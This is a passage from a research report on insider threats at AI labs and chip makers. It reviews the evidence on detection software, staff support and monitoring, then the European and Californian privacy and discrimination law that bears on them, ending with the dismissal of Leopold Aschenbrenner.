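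Yu and colleagues then built richer data by having language models play the staff of 20-person companies. Four detection methods had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT and 0.69 to 0.82 on the new data. Methods trained on CERT and tested on the new data typically flagged every harmless record. The drop shows that CERT is easy and narrow, but the new data are also simulated, so even the lower scores may be too optimistic for a real company.

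The few results from real logs are worse. Canale ran the same kinds of software on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a test team had imitated attackers. The software found the team's activity only once when allowed 100 false alarms a day. It had only login records to work with, so a company that can combine file, badge and network records should do better. But millions of the real logins looked just as unusual as the test team's, a difficulty that the CERT results had not shown.

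### Whether personnel data improved detection

The most direct test of premise 4 found evidence against it. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) trained a language model on CERT workdays written as text. Each day listed the employee's activity and a profile that included their place in the organisation and simulated personality scores. The model gave a high risk score to any day it predicted poorly.

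Angdembay then compared each insider's days of wrongdoing with the same person's normal days. Guessing would rank the day of wrongdoing higher half the time. A score based only on activity did so about 85% of the time, compared with 68% for a score based on all the data and 52% for one based only on the profile. Leaving the profile out of the score improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders.

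The model also scored the same actions as more surprising when Angdembay paired a day's activity with another employee's profile. At a real company, two engineers who copy the same files could therefore get different risk scores because their profiles differ.

This result doesn't settle premise 4. The personality scores were invented, and the profile lacked resignations and the pay and review data that *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* recommends. A fixed profile can't show which day is dangerous, whereas a resignation might. Still, the result shows that adding personal data can make detection worse, so a company should test each kind of data before relying on it.

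Canale's results support joining records, though not personal ones. For attacks that crossed several systems, linking the people, accounts and devices involved raised the share detected from 62% to 81%, with the same limit on false alarms. The software had data on who owned a laptop and who was on call, but nothing about anyone's mood or finances.

Personal signals that change slowly could also cause more false alarms. Canale's software let a person's risk score fade unless something new happened. When the time the score took to halve rose from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. Resentment or debt can last for months, and if either kept a score high for that long, almost any unusual download in that time could set off an alert.

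Some security professionals are more optimistic. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), a short paper from a US national security association, suggests using AI to detect disengagement from the tone of employees' messages, but says companies shouldn't treat every disengaged employee as a threat. It doesn't measure how well this works, and it cites several companies that sell security products. Tone can also mislead, as in Flynt's simulation, where the malicious insider deliberately wrote neutral messages while the merely disgruntled one complained.

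INSA also says, citing DCSA's website, that the government uses AI to match behaviour with psychological profiles. The council's reports on continuous vetting describe record checks and investigations, not psychological profiles. Such claims may make human-focused detection seem more established than it is.

### Matching the response to the odds

If only 8% of flags are correct, the company needs a response it can fairly impose on the other 92%. Suspending all 55 people in the example would stop four or five thefts but punish 50 innocent employees, and would probably leave some of them with a grievance. If the flagged employees instead needed a colleague's approval for large copies for two weeks, each would lose a few minutes, most of the thefts would be much harder, and the company could lift the rule without having accused anybody.

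*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* describes a hypothetical system that automatically restricts a person's access when their trust score falls. INSA also lists automatic access restrictions among the uses of AI, but wants people to make the decisions. Canale compared the two approaches in simulation. Automatic action contained 17 attacks, typically within about 9 minutes, and needed six human reviews a day. Having a person check every alert contained 32 attacks, but took about 29 minutes to contain each one and needed 76 reviews a day.

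Two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless activity. That share is low only because the simulated company had about 49 attacks a day among 200 people. At a real company, nearly all the actions would hit harmless activity. But an insider with a fast connection could copy model weights in a couple of hours, so a brief automatic pause on a very large transfer is reasonable if someone reviews it quickly. It is not reasonable to automatically cut an employee's access for weeks because of a low trust score.

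Any restriction should also end on a fixed date unless an analyst renews it. If it can end only after a review, a backlog like the one in continuous vetting can keep it in place until an analyst gets to the case. The employee should know whom to ask about the restriction, though explaining it may also warn a thief.

For the mildest responses, the company may not need a score at all. If requiring a second approval is a small enough burden to impose on 50 innocent people, it may be small enough to impose on everyone who can copy the same files. This ordinary two-person control also covers the insiders whom the software fails to flag. Personnel data are more useful for work that a company can't do for everyone, such as searching a year of someone's logs. An analyst with time for only ten such searches a week has to choose whose logs to search, and a recent resignation is a better reason to pick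 someone than a personality score.

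## Does supporting staff reduce insider harm?

A company that learns an employee is in trouble can search the employee's logs or offer help. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute recommend offering help as part of positive deterrence, which means treating staff well so that fewer of them want to do harm. Ordinary deterrence relies on the fear of getting caught, while positive deterrence is supposed to work before anyone thinks of stealing. There is little evidence that it prevents serious theft, but it intrudes on privacy less than any other human-focused defence, because a company can pay fairly and handle complaints well without collecting data on individuals.

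### How good treatment might prevent harm

*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) describes three ties that can align an employee's interests with the employer's: engagement with the job, bonds with colleagues and perceived support from the organisation.

Engaged employees find their work absorbing. An engineer who cares about a chip design has less reason to sabotage it and more to lose if they are fired. Managers can encourage engagement by paying for training and giving people work that suits their strengths.

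Bonds with colleagues may help because people hesitate to hurt a team they like and trust. Moore and colleagues suggest team building and job rotation. Rotation creates a security risk, however, because people who move between projects keep access to all of them unless the company withdraws their old permissions after each move.

Perceived support is employees' belief that the organisation values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. The theory is that people repay good treatment with loyalty and bad treatment with misconduct. Broken promises matter especially, as earlier research at the institute traced sabotage of computer systems to insiders' unmet expectations, such as a promotion that never came. Employers can therefore help by being honest with recruits about their prospects and by offering fair pay, flexible hours and a proper way to complain.

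*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later article on the same research, presents these practices as an addition to access limits and monitoring. It recommends pairing controls with supportive practices. For example, a company that monitors staff should also give them more say over their work, and one that punishes rule-breaking should offer a confidential grievance procedure. *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat* (2018) adds that misconduct may recur if a company ignores the management practices that provoked it.

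### What the Carnegie Mellon study found

Moore and colleagues began with three cases in which disgruntled insiders deliberately did harm. They used public sources to rate each insider on the three ties, from −2 to +2, early, midway and late in the case. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and bonds with colleagues in one. All three ties weakened over time. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they led the team to focus on perceived support.

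In August 2016 the team surveyed members of a group that shares information about insider threats, and one person from each of 23 organisations gave usable answers. Respondents estimated how well supported their colleagues felt and how often staff used computers to commit theft or sabotage. On a five-point scale, each extra point of support was associated with about one point less misbehaviour (slope −1.04, 95% confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). For fairness alone, the slope was −0.35.

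Both results are statistically significant, but they don't show that support reduced the misbehaviour. A company that has suffered a theft may tighten its rules, which makes staff feel less supported. Poor management could also cause both low support and misbehaviour, by treating people badly and leaving files unprotected. And because the same person rated both support and misbehaviour, someone who disliked their employer might have rated it badly on both.

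The data had other weaknesses. Only about five of the 23 respondents answered every question, so the team filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Respondents could report only the misconduct they knew about, and a company that monitors heavily will probably discover more of it. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they can't generalise their results to other organisations. The later article makes a stronger claim, that there is a "convincing body of evidence" for acting now, but much of that evidence concerns everyday misconduct at work, which is far more common than espionage.

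The team also simulated a company of about 1,000 people, roughly 150 of them disgruntled. Each year 0.2% of the disgruntled employees attacked the company, giving six incidents in 20 years. When satisfaction improved substantially, the number fell to three. This illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because the model allowed only disgruntled people to attack. Even under these assumptions, 998 of every 1,000 disgruntled employees do nothing harmful in a given year, which is a reason to fix the causes of discontent rather than investigate everyone who is unhappy.

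### Whether monitoring makes people more honest

Supporters of positive deterrence also argue that heavy monitoring can cause some of the misconduct it is meant to prevent. The best-known evidence is *Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023), which the researchers summarised in an article reposted by EQ Consultants as *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022). They first surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those whose employers monitored them were more likely to steal office equipment, damage property and ignore instructions. This could mean that employers with more misconduct do more monitoring.

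They then ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half of them that they would be monitored electronically, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored group cheated more and was more likely to hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for their behaviour, which suggests that monitoring had weakened their own sense of responsibility. Monitored participants cheated less when the researchers treated them respectfully and paid the reward they had promised.

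A much larger experiment had the opposite result. Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, hired 3,907 people online for a short data-entry job that paid $1.50. Workers could earn a bonus by phoning interior designers and either leaving a message or completing a survey. The researchers secretly controlled all the phone numbers and made sure nobody answered, so they knew which claims were false. They warned some workers, chosen at random, that 5% of jobs would be checked. Some also read a message about the employer's values.

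| Message about the employer | False bonus claims, no warning | False bonus claims, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| It values honesty and fairness | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| It gives to social and environmental causes | 8.7% | 6.0% |

The warning reduced cheating by about a third, and the message about honesty did nearly as well on its own. Using both did not reduce cheating further. Burbano and Chiles suspect that the warning undermined the message by signalling distrust. The share of workers who agreed that the employer trusted them fell from 78.1% to 72.3% among those who received the warning. Both measures worked mainly on people who were likely to cheat, and the researchers doubt that they would achieve much where misconduct is rare. Serious theft at a lab or chip maker is probably very rare.

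Monitoring also reduced theft in 392 US restaurants studied in *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013). The restaurants installed software that alerted managers to waiters who appeared to be stealing. Installation dates depended on the supplier's schedule, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with similar ones that did not yet have it. Detected theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant, and revenue rose by about 7%. Most of the improvement came from waiters who stayed and changed their behaviour.

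These findings are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on what the employer monitors. The restaurant software checked for particular tricks, such as cancelling a bill after the customer had paid cash, and servers who used them could expect to be identified. Thiel and colleagues accept that such targeted monitoring can deter theft. At a lab, the closest equivalent is an alert when someone copies a large amount of sensitive data. Taking screenshots of everyone's work every ten minutes, as one Florida company does, is more likely to make honest people feel distrusted.

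The comparison with restaurants is limited because monitoring software has many chances to detect a server who steals a few dollars each shift, while an engineer may need to copy a process recipe only once. A 22% fall in small thefts is a good result for a restaurant chain, but a chip maker could still lose its most valuable process to one person the monitoring did not deter.

### Effects on stress, trust and turnover

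Across many workplaces, the average effects of monitoring are small and mostly unfavourable. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 |
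| Stress | 34 | 0.11 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 |
| Misconduct and other harmful behaviour | 11 | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.09 means that monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the differences in misconduct between people. Only one of the misconduct studies took place in a laboratory, so most can't rule out that misconduct led to the monitoring. They also relied on reports by employees or their colleagues, and included minor misconduct such as personal internet use. The result is therefore weak evidence that monitoring causes theft, but it also doesn't support the idea that more monitoring generally makes staff behave better.

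Stress rose more in real workplaces, where the correlation was 0.16, than in laboratory studies, which found no correlation. This is unsurprising, since an employee whose pay and career depend on the results has more to worry about than the students in one experiment, who put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes.

Ravid, White and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that staff had better attitudes towards their work when monitoring was more open and less invasive. Monitoring without a stated purpose did not improve performance. A security team can tell staff that it logs every copy of the model weights but keep secret which patterns trigger an alert.

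Some recent evidence is more favourable to monitoring. In *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025) surveyed 223 employees in China twice and linked monitoring to better performance, partly through employees' greater confidence in their abilities. But the study did not measure theft, and employees who perform better are not necessarily more honest. According to the review *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, monitoring seems to improve motivation mainly in simple, repetitive jobs, and researchers know much less about its effect on complex work such as AI research.

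Evidence on turnover is scarcer. In the restaurants, servers who had previously stolen were more likely to leave once the software arrived, apparently by choice, and this suited the employer. The people most likely to leave a closely monitored lab may instead be good engineers with other offers. In a follow-up survey by Carnegie Mellon, insider-risk staff worried that relying too much on controls would drive valued employees away. Each departure would also bring another period of higher risk. Good treatment could therefore reduce insider risk by persuading people to stay, even if it had no effect on their honesty.

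### Why colleagues report or keep quiet

People who work together every day notice things that logs don't record, such as a colleague who has stopped sleeping or keeps asking about a project they don't work on. They report these things only if they think they matter, know whom to tell and expect a fair response. The intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge took it for an ordinary favour, and some OpenAI staff concluded from earlier warnings that management had other priorities.

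The likely consequences for the colleague matter too. Suppose an employee notices that a friend on the team is drinking heavily. If the only place to report it is a security hotline, the friend could lose their job, so the employee will probably wait until they are nearly certain. If a report leads to a private conversation and an offer of help, a mistaken report does little harm, so the employee can act sooner and on weaker evidence. This is a good argument for a channel that leads to help, but it rests on expectations about how people behave rather than a direct comparison of the two kinds of channel.

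Moore and colleagues recommend confidential assistance programmes, in which an impartial third party discusses personal and work problems with employees. Employees will stop using such a service unless it keeps most of what they say confidential from their employer. The company should therefore explain in advance which matters the service must report to the security team. It would be sensible for the service to keep debt, illness and grievances confidential, but report any attempt to obtain secret files or any approach from an outsider who wants them.

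Reporting can also damage the trust that positive deterrence depends on. If a company asks staff to report anyone who "seems unusual", they will tend to report people who are shy, foreign or unpopular. Rewards for reports make this worse, and an ambitious employee could use the system against a rival. Staff who know colleagues are watching for distress may hide their problems, which leaves the company knowing less than before.

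A company can reduce these dangers by asking about specific acts, such as someone borrowing a password, and by hearing the reported person's side before deciding anything. Ordinary conversations with managers may achieve more than a hotline. *A study on the positive and negative effects of different supervisor monitoring* summarises research in which supervisors who kept track of work by talking to their staff generally increased trust, though findings on supervision overall were mixed. An employee who already talks to their manager every week can mention a worry without making a formal report.

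### An engineer in debt

Moore and colleagues list personal debt among the known precursors of serious insider harm, though most people in debt never steal anything. For example, an engineer at a memory maker might owe $50,000 after a relative's medical treatment, with creditors calling her at work, and might already have asked a teammate for a loan. A stranger might then offer her $3,000 online for an hour's "consulting" about the machines she uses.

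If the company has only a security hotline, her teammate will probably say nothing, because owing money isn't misconduct. If he does report her, the security team might suspend her access while it investigates. Her colleagues would notice, and she would fear losing her salary, which would make the stranger's offer more tempting.

Now suppose the company has an assistance service, and her teammate suggests she call it. An adviser helps her agree a repayment plan, and the company advances her two months' salary under a scheme open to all staff. Her manager doesn't need to know why she applied. Her access stays the same, because the company already requires a second person's approval to copy a complete process recipe. If asking for help meant losing access, few people with sensitive jobs would ask.

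She also mentions the consulting offer. The adviser explains that she should report it to the security team, and that the company doesn't punish people for being approached. The company learns from her report what the stranger wants to know, and the security team can warn other engineers who work on the same machines.

This could still go wrong. If the debt came from gambling, she might gamble away the advance within a week. She might be too embarrassed to call, or might already have accepted the stranger's money. A rule about copying files would not stop her from describing the process to him by phone. But the offer of help is worthwhile even if she would never have sold anything, because the company keeps an experienced engineer who can concentrate on her work again. An unnecessary offer of help usually does little harm, unlike a false alarm from a measure that treats people as suspects.

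### Insiders whom support may not reach

Support may do little to stop the people who could cause the most damage. According to *I’m Sorry Dave*, insiders whom a capable outside group recruits and directs, such as those working for a hostile state, have the greatest potential to cause harm. A spy who joins a lab on a foreign state's instructions won't change sides because of benefits such as parental leave. Support may also do little to stop an employee who leaks out of conviction, since that person may already be happy at work.

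The Carnegie Mellon cases support this objection. Moore and colleagues were surprised that two of the three insiders stayed on fairly good terms with their co-workers while betraying their organisation and country, although the ratings for one of the two suggest worse relations. Better treatment might not have stopped Ding, or Chen Li-ming in the TSMC case, since neither seems to have had a grievance.

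Colleagues may still notice such insiders. A recruited agent has to obtain information, which can mean asking odd questions, volunteering for unrelated projects or borrowing someone's login. Someone with strong political convictions may talk about them. *I'm Sorry Dave* lists confidential reporting by colleagues as a standard protective measure. It also points out that most known insiders began to do harm only after they were hired, so there is often time for a co-worker to notice a change or a manager to settle a dispute. But capable insiders hide what they are doing, and the most skilled may never be found.

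Support probably does more to stop recruitment than to expose an agent who is already at work. Recruiters often have to approach several people before one agrees, and any of the others can report them. Employees who trust their employer are more likely to report an approach, especially if they have already answered a few of the recruiter's questions and fear the consequences. The Software Engineering Institute's *Positive Deterrence and its Role in Countering Extremist Acts against Organizations* (2021) also recommends positive deterrence against ideological threats. Positive deterrence may help where a grievance at work has made someone more receptive to a cause, but it is much less likely to persuade someone who objects to what the company does.

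### How little evidence personnel security has

The weak evidence for positive deterrence is typical of personnel security, the wider field that includes vetting and monitoring staff. *I'm Sorry Dave* says that many of the field's practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence" and calls the evidence on the causes of insider risk "flimsy". It was written by Paul Martin, a former head of the UK's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, their commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, adds that practitioners struggle to find valid warning signs.

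This is expert judgement, not a systematic review, but it carries some weight because Martin spent years in charge of such measures. It also counts against the idea that human-focused defences are spreading because they have been shown to work. Martin and Mercer want more observational studies and experiments, and do not conclude that companies should abandon these defences.

Experiments on theft itself would be very hard to run because serious thefts are so rare. Suppose 40 companies joined a five-year trial, and half of them introduced a good support programme that halved thefts. If the other 20 companies suffered one serious theft each, there would be 20 thefts without the programme and 10 with it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so even a trial this large could be inconclusive. Companies would also miss some thefts and might not admit to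 others.

Researchers could learn faster by measuring something that happens often. They could adapt MITRE's test with messages from a fake recruiter. A company could offer a support-based reporting channel in half its departments, chosen at random, and compare how many people in each half reported the messages. It would have to tell staff beforehand that it runs such tests and promise not to punish anyone who replied.

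## Privacy, discrimination and the right to raise concerns

Companies that monitor staff for signs of insider harm must comply with privacy and discrimination law, and they may not punish employees for reporting certain dangers. These limits restrict human-focused defences more than technical controls. For example, an employer needs a good reason to collect an engineer's travel history, but it can justify a block on copying model weights without giving any information about the people it stops.

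### European tests for lawful monitoring

In 2007 a Romanian company dismissed Bogdan Bărbulescu for sending private messages at work. He had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at the company's request to answer customers. The company recorded everything he wrote over nine days, then showed him a 45-page transcript of his exchanges with his brother and his fiancée. Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the judges found that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. They listed six things a national court should check:

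1. whether the employer gave clear notice before the monitoring began;
2. how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be stronger for reading content;
4. whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
5. what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim;
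6. whether the employee had safeguards, above all against the employer reading messages without warning.

The employee must also be able to challenge the monitoring in court. The judges wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The company had banned personal use of its computers and told staff that it had dismissed someone for breaking the rule, but neither counted as notice that it might read their messages.

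In Bărbulescu v. Romania, one of the Romanian courts had cited the risk of leaked trade secrets. The European Court of Human Rights called this risk theoretical because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu exposed the company to it. A frontier lab can point to real thefts, so it has a much stronger case for logging access to sensitive files. A general fear of espionage would still be a poor reason to read one engineer's private messages.

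A more recent European Court of Human Rights case, *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), concerned an employee's travel. Petro Guyvan's company suspected that he had been abroad on days when its attendance register showed him at work. It obtained 13 months of roaming records for his work phone, including the countries he had called from and the numbers he had been in contact with. Ukrainian courts held that none of this was his personal data, but the European judges unanimously disagreed. They said the company was entitled to such records to settle phone bills, but that tracing his whereabouts was an unrelated purpose, and that it didn't need the phone numbers or the names of the countries to establish whether he had been at work. The judges left open whether some check was justified, and faulted Ukraine's courts for never examining the question.

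Google's alert for mismatched badge scans and logins is a less intrusive way to answer the same question, because it doesn't list anyone's phone calls.

A specific suspicion can justify covert monitoring that would be unlawful as a routine practice. mind's *ECHR sets out the circumstances* describes a 2019 ruling in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket, where the employer suspected staff of theft and the national judges had examined its reasons in detail.

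These rulings apply in the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, including the UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. They bind governments, so an employee must first sue the employer in national courts. Bărbulescu waited ten years and received no damages.

### Data protection and the AI Act

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent rarely counts because staff can't freely refuse. Most security programmes rely instead on the employer's "legitimate interests". The employer must show that it needs the data to serve those interests and that the effect on staff doesn't outweigh them. It also may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, and it must assess the risks before starting large-scale monitoring.

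The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as dismissal. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can usually ask for a human to review them. A manager's signature may not exempt a decision from these restrictions. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to an insider-risk score that a security team nearly always follows.

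The EU's AI Act adds a ban on using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and breaking it can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amended Act. In its guidance, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, and "safety" as meaning life and health, which excludes preventing theft. Software that detects stress in an engineer's voice is therefore illegal. Software that assesses the tone of written messages, which the security association INSA suggests using, probably falls outside the ban but still has to satisfy the other rules.

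Monitoring software can be "high-risk" under the EU AI Act. Employers may use high-risk systems, but they must tell workers and their representatives first, keep logs and have a competent person oversee the system. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and systems already on the market by then will be covered only if they are substantially modified later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Detection software changes often, so that exemption may not last long.

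It is unclear whether insider-threat software is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat "employee risk profiling" as monitoring of behaviour, which is high-risk, but exclude systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets. An alert that goes off when anyone copies model weights probably fits the exclusion. A score based on an engineer's reviews, travel and posts looks much more like risk profiling, even if the company wants it only to protect its assets. If the final guidelines keep this distinction, the heaviest duties will apply to human-focused defences and not to most technical controls.

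A company can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person approve each decision, or by splitting one system into parts that look harmless on their own. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor tasks, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that monitoring tools based on behavioural scores don't qualify, because they profile people. The Commission was expected to finish its non-binding guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

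### Federal law and California's rules

US federal law gives employers much more freedom. The Wiretap Act, under which prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan over the recorder at OpenAI, generally lets companies monitor messages on their own systems if staff have consented, usually by accepting a written policy. Employers, like employees, could still commit an offence under the Act by hiding a recorder in a meeting room. A related law bars employers from breaking into personal email accounts, and labour law bars them from spying on staff who are organising to improve their pay or conditions.

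Background checks have tighter limits. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers to get a person's written permission before paying an outside firm for a report on them. Before rejecting or dismissing someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy so that they can correct mistakes. Investigations of suspected misconduct are partly exempt. Another federal law bans most private employers from using lie detectors, except when investigating a specific loss. Disability law restricts psychological tests that could reveal a mental disorder, which makes it even harder to screen engineers for "dark" personality traits.

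California goes further. It restricts credit checks but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover many engineers at a lab or chip maker. Most employers can ask about criminal convictions only after making a conditional job offer. The state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, has fully covered employees since 2023. They are entitled to know what information a large company collects about them and why, and to ask to see, correct or delete it, with exceptions that include some security uses.

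California's new rules on automated decisions apply to employers from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Littler, a company that uses the technology for employment decisions without meaningful human involvement will have to carry out a detailed risk assessment, notify staff beforehand and honour certain rights to opt out and to see how the system was used. WGA's *Updated CPPA Regulations Impacting HR Compliance* adds that the notice should explain which data the tool uses and how it works. Meaningful human involvement therefore matters more in California than under the AI Act, where it doesn't change a system's classification.

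Some monitoring needs a risk assessment even if people make all the decisions. Thompson Coburn (2026), another law firm, says the triggers include using sensitive personal information and making some automated inferences about people. A company must complete the assessment before the monitoring starts, or by 31 December 2027 if the monitoring began before 2026.

### A scoring programme in the EU and California

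Suppose a lab with offices in Paris and San Francisco wants to score its engineers on file access, performance reviews, travel and public social media posts. The table shows how the general rules apply to each source. Individual EU countries can have stricter laws. In Germany, for example, a works council, which staff elect to represent them, must agree to any technology that can monitor staff.

| Source | Place | Likely to be lawful | Needs notice or an assessment | Barred, or very hard to justify |
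|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | EU | Logging who opens and copies sensitive files | Notice to staff and a data protection assessment | Routinely reading private messages without warning |
| File access | California | Logging activity on company systems | Notice, and a risk assessment if software draws conclusions about individuals | Breaking into personal accounts |
| Performance reviews | EU | Telling the security team that someone has resigned | Assessment of whether security is compatible with the original purpose | Dismissal by software alone, in most cases |
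| Performance reviews | California | Using reviews for a purpose staff know about | Updated notice and a risk assessment | Lower scores for medical leave or union activity |
| Travel | EU | Checking business trips and the location of logins | Notice and an assessment | Reconstructing private holidays from phone records |
| Travel | California | Checking business trips and the location of logins | Notice, and a risk assessment for precise location data | A hidden tracker on an employee's car, or lower scores for visiting family in a particular country |
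| Public posts | EU | Reading a post that bears on a specific suspicion | Notice and an assessment | Scoring political, religious or union views |
| Public posts | California | Reading posts that anyone can see | Written permission if an outside firm compiles a report | Demanding passwords, or punishing political activity |

The combined score is harder to defend than its parts because the lab would have to explain under the GDPR why it needs all four sources. Data that don't improve detection can hardly be necessary, and profile data made detection worse in Angdembay's simulated test.

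How the lab uses the score also matters. In California, requiring a colleague's approval to copy large amounts of data would probably not count as a significant employment decision, but an automatic suspension would. In both places, anyone deciding on a suspension should be able to see the evidence behind the score and disagree with it.

A more modest programme would avoid most of these problems. The lab could log access to its most sensitive files, compare badge scans with logins, and tell the security team when someone resigns. It could leave out reviews and social media unless an investigator had a specific reason to check them. These measures would have picked up most of the warning signs about Linwei Ding that were available inside Google. The resulting system would consist mostly of technical controls.

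### What the China Initiative did

Discrimination law limits whom a company watches as well as how. The best-known cautionary example is the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice launched in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and ended in February 2022. It covered companies and hackers, but its cases against university scientists drew the most criticism. Many of those cases concerned undisclosed links with Chinese institutions and did not allege the theft of secrets.

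Prosecutors brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent, and most ended in acquittals or hung juries, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*. Prosecutors dropped other cases before trial, including the one against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT. The Justice Department said it ended the programme, known as the China Initiative, because of a perception that it treated people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

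The initiative may have driven away some of the people the US most wanted to keep. Researchers led by Yu Xie traced scientists' careers through the affiliations on their papers and found that 900 scientists of Chinese descent left the US in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, according to AsAmNews' *Chinese scientists leaving the U.S. as many feel unwelcomed* (2023). A summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports that departures rose by 75% after 2018 and two-thirds of those who left went to China. If the 75% covers the three years to 2021, departures grew by about 20% a year during the initiative, up from about 7% a year before it.

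The initiative can't explain all of this. Departures were already rising, Chinese universities were recruiting heavily, and the pandemic disrupted travel and visas. But the researchers also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities and found that 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% avoided applying for federal grants. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, and the results may not apply to engineers in industry. Even so, the survey suggests that fear contributed.

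A similar loss of confidence could do AI labs a lot of harm. MacroPolo, a US research group, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the US. A degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born, but a lab that drove away researchers from China would lose many of its best people. Some would probably take their knowledge to a competitor, which is what the security team is trying to prevent.

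### Conduct and exposure instead of nationality

Foreign states put pressure on people abroad, and a lab would be negligent to ignore it. A government can threaten relatives who live under its control, withhold a passport or appeal to patriotism. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. An engineer with parents in Shanghai may therefore face a risk that an equally loyal colleague with parents in Ohio does not.

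The risk of coercion is a good reason to prepare for it, but a poor reason to screen people by nationality. Screening by nationality, like screening by any fixed trait, flags far too many harmless people. It also misses insiders of other nationalities, such as Robert Hanssen, an American, and the engineers convicted in the TSMC case.

Employers can screen people for conduct, such as running an undeclared company or borrowing a password. They can also screen for exposure, which is how easily an outsider could put pressure on someone and how much damage that person could do. Relatives in a coercive state can increase exposure, but so can large debts, a secret affair or a spouse who works for a competitor.

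A company that asks only about relatives abroad is in effect screening by nationality. As with conflicts of interest, it should ask everyone with similar access the same questions, and it should respond to the answers with help. For example, it could give an engineer the name of a security officer to call if someone contacts her parents. If the company took her off a project because of her answer, other engineers would probably hide their relatives from it. The company should also count how many people it flags from each group, because a rule that looks neutral can still affect mainly one group.

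Such a rule could also be illegal. US federal law prohibits discrimination by national origin and, in most cases, bars employers from preferring citizens over permanent residents and refugees. The Commission's draft guidelines similarly warn that software that assigns work must not use supposedly neutral criteria as proxies for nationality or ethnicity.

Export law is an important exception, especially for chip makers. Under US rules, showing certain controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, and the employer may need a licence. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents. Some employers have interpreted it too broadly. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens. Employers should therefore use the rule to check whether they need a licence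 to share a particular technology with someone, not to decide whom they trust.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

An engineer who suspects that a lab is hiding a danger may open files outside her usual work, copy some of them and contact someone outside the company. A thief may do the same, and monitoring software can't reliably tell the two apart. A company with something to hide also has a motive to treat the engineer as a thief.

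OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, shows how hard such cases are to judge. In April 2024 the news site The Information reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information (Hemmadi, 2024, *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*). The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

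On a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo about weaknesses in OpenAI's security and later shared it with the board, after which the personnel department gave him a formal warning. According to him, a member of that department said it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. He also said the company had told him the memo was a reason for his dismissal and had questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI also accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information with outsiders. He denied this, saying he had removed anything sensitive before sending it to three researchers for comment.

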